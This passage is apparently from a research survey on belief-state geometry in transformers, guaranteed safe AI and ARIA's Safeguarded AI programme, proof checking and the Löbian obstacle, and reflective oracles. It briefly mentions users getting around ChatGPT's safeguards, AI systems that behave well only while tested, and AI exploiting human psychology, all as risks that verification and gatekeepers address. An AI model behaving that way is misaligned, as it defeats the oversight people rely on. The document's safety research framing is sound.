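A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. One called Mess3 has three states, each matched to one of the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 90% and moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then emits the letter for its current state with probability 85% and each of the other letters with probability 7.5%.

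An observer who knows these numbers but not the current state has a *belief*, meaning a probability for each state. If η is the list of these probabilities and T(x) is a matrix with the probability of each move together with the letter x, the new belief after seeing x is

> η′ = η T(x) ÷ (the sum of the entries of η T(x))

The observer updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If it starts with a probability of one third on each state and sees an A, the probabilities become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. It then sees a B.

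1. Before looking at the letter, the observer allows for a possible move. The probability of state A falls to 0.7725, and the other two rise to 0.11375 each.
2. Each is multiplied by the chance that the state would emit a B, which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085.
3. These add up to 0.1632. Dividing by that sum gives 36%, 59% and 5%.

| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
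| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| A, B | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| B, A | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| A, A, B | 54% | 42% | 4% |

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Every letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region towards its own corner, and the next letter does the same to the result. There are therefore three possible beliefs after one letter, nine after two and twenty-seven after three. Apart from the starting point, the full set of beliefs consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies, so it is a fractal even though the process has only three states.

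### The 2024 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal inside a transformer. They trained a small four-layer network to predict the next letter in sequences from Mess3, with a context of ten letters. They never gave it the hidden states. At each position in a text, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In this network, the list had 64 numbers.

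For every input, Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief b and recorded the activations a. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b. A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten the activations but cannot apply Bayes' rule, so a good fit suggests that the network has already done most of the Bayesian updating.

The map recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which means a typical probability was off by roughly two percentage points. The fit improved gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it. The fit also remained good when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on a random fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

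Mess3 is a limited test because its next-letter probabilities, which a network needs anyway, determine the belief. The second process in the experiment, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer can have 36 distinct beliefs about it, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of points in the network's representation with the distances between the correct beliefs. The R² was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.31 when they used differences in next-bit predictions instead of distances between beliefs.

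For RRXOR, no single layer contained the whole pattern, and the map recovered it only from all the layers together. This is compatible with the theory, because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction. The theory also doesn't require a linear representation. A transformer since built by hand solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linearity is an empirical fact about what training produces. The 2024 paper did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

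### How a network can hold so many beliefs

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one observation at a time, but a transformer's attention heads process all earlier positions at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the best approximation to Bayesian updating for a mechanism that can only add up separate contributions from earlier positions. This approximation gives a different pattern from the correct beliefs. According to a progress report by Simplex (2025), the activations just after the first attention layer match the altered pattern well, though not perfectly, and later processing brings them closer to the correct beliefs. The theory therefore makes predictions about intermediate steps as well as the end result.

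Size is a harder problem, because a belief over a million states needs almost a million numbers and the residual streams of real language models have only thousands. One way to save space is to drop the assumption that hidden states are mutually exclusive. A device with a single quantum bit could generate some random sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and older recurrent networks on such a sequence, and a linear map recovered the quantum bit's states from both. The networks are ordinary software that stores a few real numbers, and the mathematics of a quantum bit describes a compact way of using them.

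A transformer can also keep a separate belief about each part of the process that generates its data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five three-state processes in parallel and turned each combination of their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10, and they lose no information as long as each token gives independent evidence about each process. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135.

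They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so its uncertainty about one process depends on its uncertainty about the others, and keeping separate beliefs about each process no longer gives the best predictions. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training. When the noise was heavy, they used more dimensions later, as training continued to reward better predictions. This is fairly strong evidence that gradient descent favours representing the world as separate parts, at least in networks with four layers.

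### From small networks to language models

A language model's training data comes from many sources, so the model has to infer both which source produced the text and what state that source is in. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow et al., 2025) argues that this inference accounts for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

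Simplex illustrates the idea with 29 coins whose chances of heads run in equal steps from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose the fair coin is picked, but the predictor isn't told which coin it is. Before the first toss, the best predictor gives heads a 50% chance, which is correct and has an expected loss of one bit. If the first toss is heads, the coin is more likely to be one biased towards heads, so the predicted chance of heads rises to about 66% and the expected loss on the next toss rises to 1.07 bits. Predictions get worse before they improve because the predictor has to allow for all the other coins it was trained on. Simplex's trained networks showed the same temporary rise in loss.

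The most direct test on existing language models came in September 2026. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. Thirty of the processes were new, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them before. By the last 5,000 letters, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. R² was very low for shuffled or random beliefs.

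Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations so that they encoded a different belief over the last ten letters. The models' predictions moved towards what that belief implies, but did not when a random belief was inserted. This supplies some of the causal evidence that was missing in 2024. However, the next-letter probabilities are themselves part of the belief, and they could not establish that the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

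Their results have other limits. They chose processes with little randomness that language models were already known to predict well. Even so, for most processes, the largest model's predictions were only about as accurate as those of a rule based on full knowledge of the process but applied to only the last three to five letters. For three of the four families of processes, activations from sequences with no long-range structure also gave surprisingly high R² values. The difference between the real and simplified sequences did grow where the theory predicted, which is better evidence than the high values alone.

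*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves closer to real language by training a model on otherwise natural-looking documents that contain a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map from the model's activations recovers a noisy version of the ideal observer's belief about the variable. Here too, the experimenters could calculate the correct beliefs because they had planted the variable. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs and compare them with a model's activations.

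### The founders of Simplex

Neither founder came from alignment research. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and more than ten years of experience in neuroscience, according to MATS, and was training rats at Stanford to study expectation in the visual cortex when ChatGPT came out. Its abilities contradicted much of what Shai believed about how intelligence had to work. Shai had read about computational mechanics years earlier and recommended it to lab colleagues, but hadn't found a use for it. Riechers earned a doctorate in theoretical physics in Crutchfield's group at the University of California, Davis, and then, according to MATS, spent five years at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

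Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel brought Riechers and Shai together. He wrote to Riechers unprompted to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy and replied that the theory would not apply, because it was about systems that change over time and a transformer passes information in one direction through its layers. He changed his mind when he realised that the relevant change happens along the text, as each new word arrives. Shai had met Gietelink Oldenziel at a rationality event and raised the same objection. With the physicist Sarah Marzen, they began the work that led to the 2024 paper. Riechers went through MATS in early 2024, while Shai was an affiliate of PIBBSS.

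None of the fourteen MIRI researchers traced earlier co-wrote any of these papers. The closest connection is Gietelink Oldenziel, whose affiliations on the 2024 paper include Timaeus, the singular learning theory group that Evan Hubinger advises. That connection is too indirect to count as a personnel link.

The funding does not connect this work to MIRI either. The first write-up of the 2024 experiment credits a Lightspeed Grant, and Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, names Simplex as a grantee of the Astera Institute. On Manifund, Shai mentioned $30,000 in early commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also gave Abram Demski a small grant. But that fund supports many kinds of alignment research, so sharing it as a funder is little evidence of a shared source of ideas.

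### A shared question with a different source

The 2024 paper, the February 2026 preprint on factored representations, and the September 2026 conference paper by Balcells and colleagues cite no work by MIRI. Their full reference lists, which run to 33 entries in the 2024 paper, don't include "Logical Induction", "Embedded Agency" or any tiling paper. Balcells and colleagues do cite a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of MIRI's work appeared, so they didn't exclude such sources. They also cite papers co-written by Buck Shlegeris and Lisa Thiergart, who are known in alignment research, but those papers are about finding and steering mechanisms in language models.

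The program shares a question with agent foundations, which is what model of the world a good predictor must hold. Soares and Fallenstein put realistic world models on MIRI's 2014 agenda, and Demski and Garrabrant returned to the subject in 2018. But Shai and colleagues introduce the question through a dispute in machine learning over whether language models understand anything or are "stochastic parrots". Their answer comes from Shalizi and Crutchfield, who published it twelve years before the first tiling paper. In a forum comment, Shai recommended Crutchfield's work to another researcher as a way to describe how far one can abstract a system, so in that exchange, at least, the ideas came into alignment from physics.

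The two programs also make opposite assumptions about the observer. In the standard theory, the observer knows the process exactly and is uncertain only about its current state. Realizability therefore holds by construction, since a hidden Markov model with enough states can describe any sequence. The observer is outside the process, as the player Alexei is outside his video game, but unlike Alexei it cannot affect what it observes.

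Filan raised this gap in the 2024 interview by asking how the theory deals with systems that act. Riechers mentioned preliminary work on devices with both inputs and outputs. Shai hoped it might eventually explain what it means for an agent to contain a model of itself, which is very close to one of the questions in "Embedded Agency". This makes it a problem link, though in 2024 such an explanation was only a hope.

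Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) have since developed part of that work in *Beliefs in feedback*. They connect two such devices so that each one's output is the other's input, then train a transformer on the record of their exchange. The transformer represents a separate belief about each device, and changing one of these beliefs shifts its predictions almost exactly as the theory predicts, although this did not work for every process they tried. They also prove that any pair of interacting data streams can be described as two agents in a loop, so such a description cannot show that real agents produced the data. The agents in this theory have memories but no goals, and the transformer predicts their exchange without taking part in it.

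## Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that aim for numerical safety guarantees, like those society expects for aircraft and nuclear power plants. In these proposals, people build a world model separately, often with the help of AI, and use it to decide what an AI system may do. Researchers at Simplex instead look for the world model that a network forms by itself during training.

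"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing alone cannot provide safety guarantees, because testers may miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts, none of which requires anyone to understand how the AI system itself works. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound that others can audit.

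### The formal definition

An appendix to the paper formalizes this. Let A be the set of possible actions, S the set of world states and O the set of possible observations.

- A *policy* π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action.
- A *world model* m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state.
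- A *specification* ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident.
- A *verifier* V computes or estimates that number and returns a set of possible values, such as an interval.

A guaranteed safe AI system has four components, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, and the verifier's output V(π, m) must lie within a permissible set.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty does not come with probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. If a coin's chance of heads is known only to be between 40% and 60%, the set contains one distribution for each chance in that range, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

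### Three days at a dam

Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a dam. The water level can be normal, high or overflowing, and a day of heavy rain raises it by one step. The chance of heavy rain each day is between 1% and 4%, and nobody knows more than that. The level starts at normal, and the probability of an overflow within three days must be below 0.4%.

A cautious policy opens the gate whenever the level is high, so that one dry day brings it back to normal. An overflow then requires heavy rain on two days in a row. If the chance of rain is p, the probability of this is

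> p² + (1 − p)p²

where the first term is for rain on the first two days and the second is for a dry day followed by two wet ones. The result is 0.02% when p is 1% and 0.31% when p is 4%. More rain on any day can only make an overflow more likely, so these are the extremes even if p varies from day to day. The whole interval is below 0.4%, and the verifier approves the policy.

A second policy keeps the gate shut to save water, so the level stays high after rain. The reservoir now overflows if at least two of three days are wet, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. This probability ranges from 0.03% to 0.47%, so the verifier rejects the policy. If the world model had contained only a best guess of 2.5% for p, the result would have been 0.18% and the verifier would have approved the policy.

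These bounds hold only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for when it might be wrong. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Suppose the gate has a 0.1% chance of jamming each day, which the model ignores. Over three days this adds about 0.3 percentage points to the risk, so the bound for the cautious policy rises to about 0.61% and that policy fails too. Over a year, the guaranteed chance that the model stays right falls to 69%. One remedy is to approve a system for a short period, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode.

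Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers on a scale from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof that a person can read and check. Levels 6 and 7 cover methods that are certain to reach the right answer only in the limit. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier must also show how much it has left unchecked at any time. Most of the theorems about logical inductors are limit results that don't bound how long convergence takes, so such guarantees would fall short of level 8.

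### Whether anyone can build the models

The dam is easy to model because it has three states and one source of risk. Critics doubt that anyone can model the situations in which advanced AI would be dangerous. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, collected their arguments and replied to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic, Andrew Dickson, had written that any proofs would be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example was the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its guarantee covered only whether the software would run as designed, and nobody had proved that the landing would succeed.

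Ammann agrees that no model matches the world exactly but says that a model only has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies must be true, even if it leaves many questions open. For example, a model might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not what the temperature will be. Soundness is weaker than realizability in its usual form, because no single hypothesis has to be exactly right as long as the truth lies within the range that the model allows.

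She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound, so the robot shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can be sound. She proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a more conservative controller if observations stop matching the model.

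Allowing for almost anything is an easy way to make a model sound, but the model then guarantees very little. If the chance of heavy rain at the dam could be as high as 20%, the bound for the cautious policy would rise from 0.31% to 7.2%. People are much harder to predict than rain, and one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, which an AI system might learn to exploit. Another called the idea that useful sound models are feasible "risible".

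Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the world model should instead allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, but the set may have to be so large that the bounds become useless. They argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. Even if they are, people may not be able to read or check them.

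The best reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so does not make them more likely to be true.

Specifications raise a similar problem. The paper's other appendix defines harm, roughly, as causing an outcome worse than some default when an alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose the default is a patient's normal recovery, which scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a medical AI chooses a drug that leads to a score of 0.4. The choice was harmful if the only other drug would have led to 0.8, but not if it would have led to 0.3. To use this definition, someone must supply the default, the scores and the results of every alternative, which Dalrymple and colleagues call "to put it mildly, a challenge".

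A simpler proxy for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Taylor proposed the quantilizer at MIRI to address the same problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discussed under robust delegation. The connection is a shared problem, although Dalrymple and colleagues do not cite Taylor.

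Many useful specifications are much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. One can also define safety for a self-driving car as a whole, even if nobody can define correct pedestrian recognition for its cameras. The critics' objection is therefore strong for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, but much weaker for software and narrow-purpose machines.

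### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple designed the programme and set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Frontier AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, and would search for proofs. The frontier models would then become the starting point for systems that are easier to verify. Together these parts would form a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI system to act only within agreed limits.

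ARIA planned to demonstrate this in at least one area where failures are costly, such as electricity grids or clinical trials. ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million in its first call for proposals. Dalrymple also hoped to change the incentives of countries and companies racing to build advanced AI. They might agree to follow the gatekeeper approach if they believed it could make powerful AI safe within 15 years while preserving more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

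In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so AI would probably gain many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

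ARIA later cancelled the planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann gave another reason in the second version of the programme's plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026): timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

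By then, Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann after almost three years as programme director, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). He is now a technical adviser. ARIA usually appoints directors for three years, so his move does not suggest that the agency had lost confidence in him or in the programme.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, but the new focus also suits the method better, because a world model for software mainly has to cover the programming language, the machine it runs on and what an attacker can do. These are easier to describe than a society. The earlier projects on physical systems will run to completion, but they will provide less evidence than ARIA first planned about whether anyone can build sound models of such systems.

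### The authors and the origin of the paper

Four co-authors, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, write that they realised at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 how similar their research agendas were, and that this was a key cause of the paper. Dalrymple also thanks Eric Drexler, whose "open agency model" divides an AI system into parts that specify a task, solve it and check the solution. The four do not claim that this three-part design is new. They suggest that the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, was arguably the first to have it. They do not mention MIRI in this account of the paper's origins.

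The authors come from several fields, though some could fit under more than one heading.

| Main field or role | Authors |
|---|---|
| Formal verification | Sanjit Seshia, Alessandro Abate, Clark Barrett, Jeannette Wing |
| AI and machine learning | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Christian Szegedy, Joar Skalse, Ding Zhao |
| Probabilistic programming and cognitive science | Joshua Tenenbaum, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
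| Causality and reasoning under uncertainty | Joseph Halpern |
| Physics, later AI safety | Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro |
| Leading or coordinating research programmes | David Dalrymple, Nora Ammann, Ben Goldhaber |

Skalse, one of this paper's two lead authors, is the only personnel link to MIRI found. Skalse had earlier co-written the mesa-optimizer paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization", with Hubinger and with Garrabrant, who was then on MIRI's staff. That paper was about goals that form during training, and Skalse's later papers in the reference list are mostly about reward functions, so this link probably passed on little of the mathematics of agent foundations. Omohundro and Russell only advised MIRI, and none of the other fourteen authors is known to have held a position there or written a paper with its staff.

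Some of the authors knew people from MIRI's circle. Dalrymple and Hubinger both advised Timaeus, and Ammann's affiliation on the paper is PIBBSS, where Demski has mentored fellows. But most of the expertise came from academic fields that had studied proof and uncertainty long before MIRI did.

### What the papers cite

Version 3 of the paper, from July 2024, has a long reference list that includes none of the three works. It does include five works by MIRI or its researchers:

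- Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001), in a list of warnings about advanced AI that starts with Samuel Butler in 1863
- "Corrigibility" (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, as an example of rules that make a system safer without guaranteeing safety, and for the meaning of "corrigible"
- Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law (2019), for the way a measure can fail once a system optimises for it
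- "Risks from Learned Optimization", for the danger that a system adopts the wrong goal, or behaves well only while people are testing it
- Kosoy's post "Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" (2021), as one of several treatments of uncertainty without probabilities

The first four describe dangers or partial remedies, much like the MIRI works that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite. Only Kosoy's post concerns the framework's mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues cite it alongside work by mathematicians, computer scientists and roboticists.

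The list also contains six other papers that Armstrong co-wrote and two machine learning papers that Christiano co-wrote. One of the paper's charts, which ranks ways of building world models, includes the label "Agent Foundations" without a reference. The paper therefore names MIRI's program but does not cite its central results. It does cite two books by Watanabe as steps towards a theory of how neural networks generalise.

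Two later documents from ARIA give a similar result. Version 1.1 of Dalrymple's programme plan lists 63 sources, including Kosoy and Appel's version of "Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" but none of the three works. In an appendix of open problems, Dalrymple notes that Kosoy and Appel's way of combining sets of distributions with possible failure to terminate is much the same as one that Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli published in computer science, and asks whether researchers can unify the two.

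This is the program's most direct use of MIRI-related mathematics, because it puts a former research associate's theory on a funder's list of problems. But the plan describes the two as independent discoveries, and Kosoy and Appel were motivated only by AI safety. ARIA could therefore have found most of this structure in computer science if MIRI had never existed. The reading list in Ammann's 2026 version of the plan has 17 works, none from MIRI.

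### Proof certificates and the tiling problem

The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues propose raises the question behind the tiling problem, which is what a proof entitles someone to do. Their paper does not mention Löb's theorem, which in the tiling problem keeps an agent A₁ from approving a successor that will act on proofs, in the theory T that both agents use, that A₁ has not seen.

An outside verifier can avoid the difficulty by checking each proof separately. The AI system submits a policy or an action with a proof in T that it is safe, and the verifier checks the proof line by line. The verifier does not need a general assurance about T, because it has a proof of this particular conclusion. The AI system does the harder task of finding the proof, and a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it. A₁ can therefore benefit from a more capable successor, but it has to approve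 every decision the successor makes.

Ammann describes a design that makes frequent approval more practical. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler, more conservative one in reserve. Before each move, the verifier checks only that the simpler controller could still return the system to safety a step or two later. If the next check fails, the simpler controller takes over, so the system never has to rely on a proof that has not been completed.

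T can prove in advance that some kinds of evidence are reliable. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, rather like its energy. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable. T can prove, as an ordinary theorem, that every function meeting the precise conditions guarantees stability. A₁ could therefore approve a successor that acts only on certificates of this kind, including ones that nobody has found yet. This works because certificates in a fixed format can establish much less than T can, which is also why a theory can trust a weaker one in the tiling problem.

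The obstacle returns when the certificates can be any proofs in T and someone wants to prove the whole arrangement safe. Dalrymple's plan calls for a formally verified proof checker. Verification can show that the checker accepts only correct deductions from T's axioms. But T cannot prove that everything its axioms imply is true, so that assurance must come from a stronger theory, which cannot prove this about itself either.

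The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that people face this problem too, since a person who builds an AI system is in the same position as A₁. It proposes that an agent simply believe, outside its formal logic, that the logic is reliable. A commenter replied that this only creates a new system, which trusts the old one but not itself.

So checking proofs one at a time avoids the Löbian obstacle, but guaranteeing the verifier as a whole only shifts the obstacle to the people who decide which axioms to trust. Ammann accepts this dependence on axioms, writing that any theorem in the programme's planned database will be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". In practice this is a small concession, because mathematicians have used the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. The world model is a greater concern, since it can be wrong if,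 for example, it assumes a gate will work and the gate jams.

MIRI, however, wanted to understand agents that can rewrite any part of themselves, including the part that checks proofs. If an AI system proposed a new verifier that used the same axioms, the old verifier would have to approve all the new one's future decisions without checking their proofs, and would face the full Löbian obstacle. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this case as long as people keep control of the verifier and its axioms.

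## Later work on agents that cannot model their whole environment

In guaranteed safe AI, people choose the world model and keep the verifier outside the system it checks. An agent that must model the world itself has a harder task if the world contains that agent, or others just as capable. Demski and Garrabrant discussed this problem in 2018 under the name "embedded world models". Researchers have since continued work on two approaches that MIRI staff or associates started. Reflective oracles expand an agent's set of hypotheses so that it includes agents of the same kind. Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to leave most of the world undescribed.

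### Why AIXI may fail to predict another AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, using rising estimates that converge to the true value. AIXI's own choices are too hard to compute this way, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses, and the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth does not apply. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two AIXIs playing a repeated game are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other or to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

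Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses does not help, because when one player adds the other's strategy, its beliefs change and so does its best reply. The other player must then add this new reply, which changes its own best reply, and so on. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best reply to any reasonable belief about that class. Finding a large class with this property is the grain of truth problem, which goes back to Kalai and Lehrer (1993).

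Small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the class consists of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property.

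### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. An oracle that can tell whether any ordinary program will halt is no use to two players who both have it, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle. A question consists of a machine M, which may toss coins and call the oracle, and a probability p. For machines that always halt and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

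> O(M, p) = 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p
>
> O(M, p) = 0 if M outputs 1 with probability less than p

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents a paradox. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1 and outputs 1 if it answers 0. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong, because M would always output the opposite.

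If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were more than one half, the rules would require the oracle always to answer 1, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were less than one half, the rules would require the oracle always to answer 0, making 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 1/2, and M outputs 1 exactly half the time. If M asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

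Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all machines at once. They also showed how an agent can use it to choose between two actions, 1 and 0, with expected utilities u₁ and u₀ between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

> (u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. The agent never has to simulate its opponents, so it avoids the endless loop in which each player simulates the other.

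In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Even wins $1 if the choices match, and Odd wins $1 if they differ. Suppose the oracle made Odd play heads 60% of the time. Even's machine for heads would output 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.6, so the oracle would have to make Even play heads every time. Odd would then do better with tails, so the oracle would have to make Odd play tails every time, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

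Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of the games they play comes from some reflective oracle. These agents treat an opponent as just another part of the environment, whereas standard game theory begins with a list of players and treats them differently from everything else.

#### The result of 2016

The 2015 existence proof did not show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike, then at the Australian National University, and Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI proved that a *limit-computable* one exists. For each of this oracle's answers, a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, although nobody can tell in general how close the latest guess is.

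Their program works through a list of all possible questions:

1. At stage k, it considers tables of answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. There are only finitely many.
2. It runs the machines in these questions for k steps, taking the oracle's answers from the table.
3. It rejects any table that already breaks the rules and tries to extend the others to stage k + 1.

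Rounded versions of a true reflective oracle pass every test, so the search always has a candidate to try. It may follow a wrong table for a long time before it has to backtrack, so no guess is certain to be final.

The result also implies that a reflective oracle cannot decide which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use that ability to work out the oracle's answer about the machine itself, without asking for it, and then reliably do the opposite, so the coin toss that resolves the paradox would no longer help.

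Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to suitable beliefs about the class. They also showed that players in an unknown game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they explore by Thompson sampling. Such a player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

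### Three papers from 2025

#### Predicting actions and observations together

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter, who invented AIXI, asked whether AIXI needs an oracle. The simplest way to make AIXI part of its world is to have it use a single distribution to predict the whole sequence of its own actions and observations. People had usually assumed that this "joint AIXI" fails, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

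Wyeth and Hutter found that joint AIXI can fail in about the easiest environment possible, one that repeats each action back as a reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability its model gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero as the sequence grows, while for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number. This happens because joint AIXI also weights its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so a hypothesis that predicts the rewards badly can keep its weight by predicting the actions well.

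This is a weaker failure than people had assumed. No program can generate the bad sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. Rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to one is a small repair that lets the model learn any deterministic environment. Whether this also works for random environments is an open problem.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor published in 2015, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Its hypotheses include agents like itself, so the problems of joint AIXI do not arise. The agent still has unlimited computing power, which they see as its one serious limitation because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

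#### Players who share an oracle

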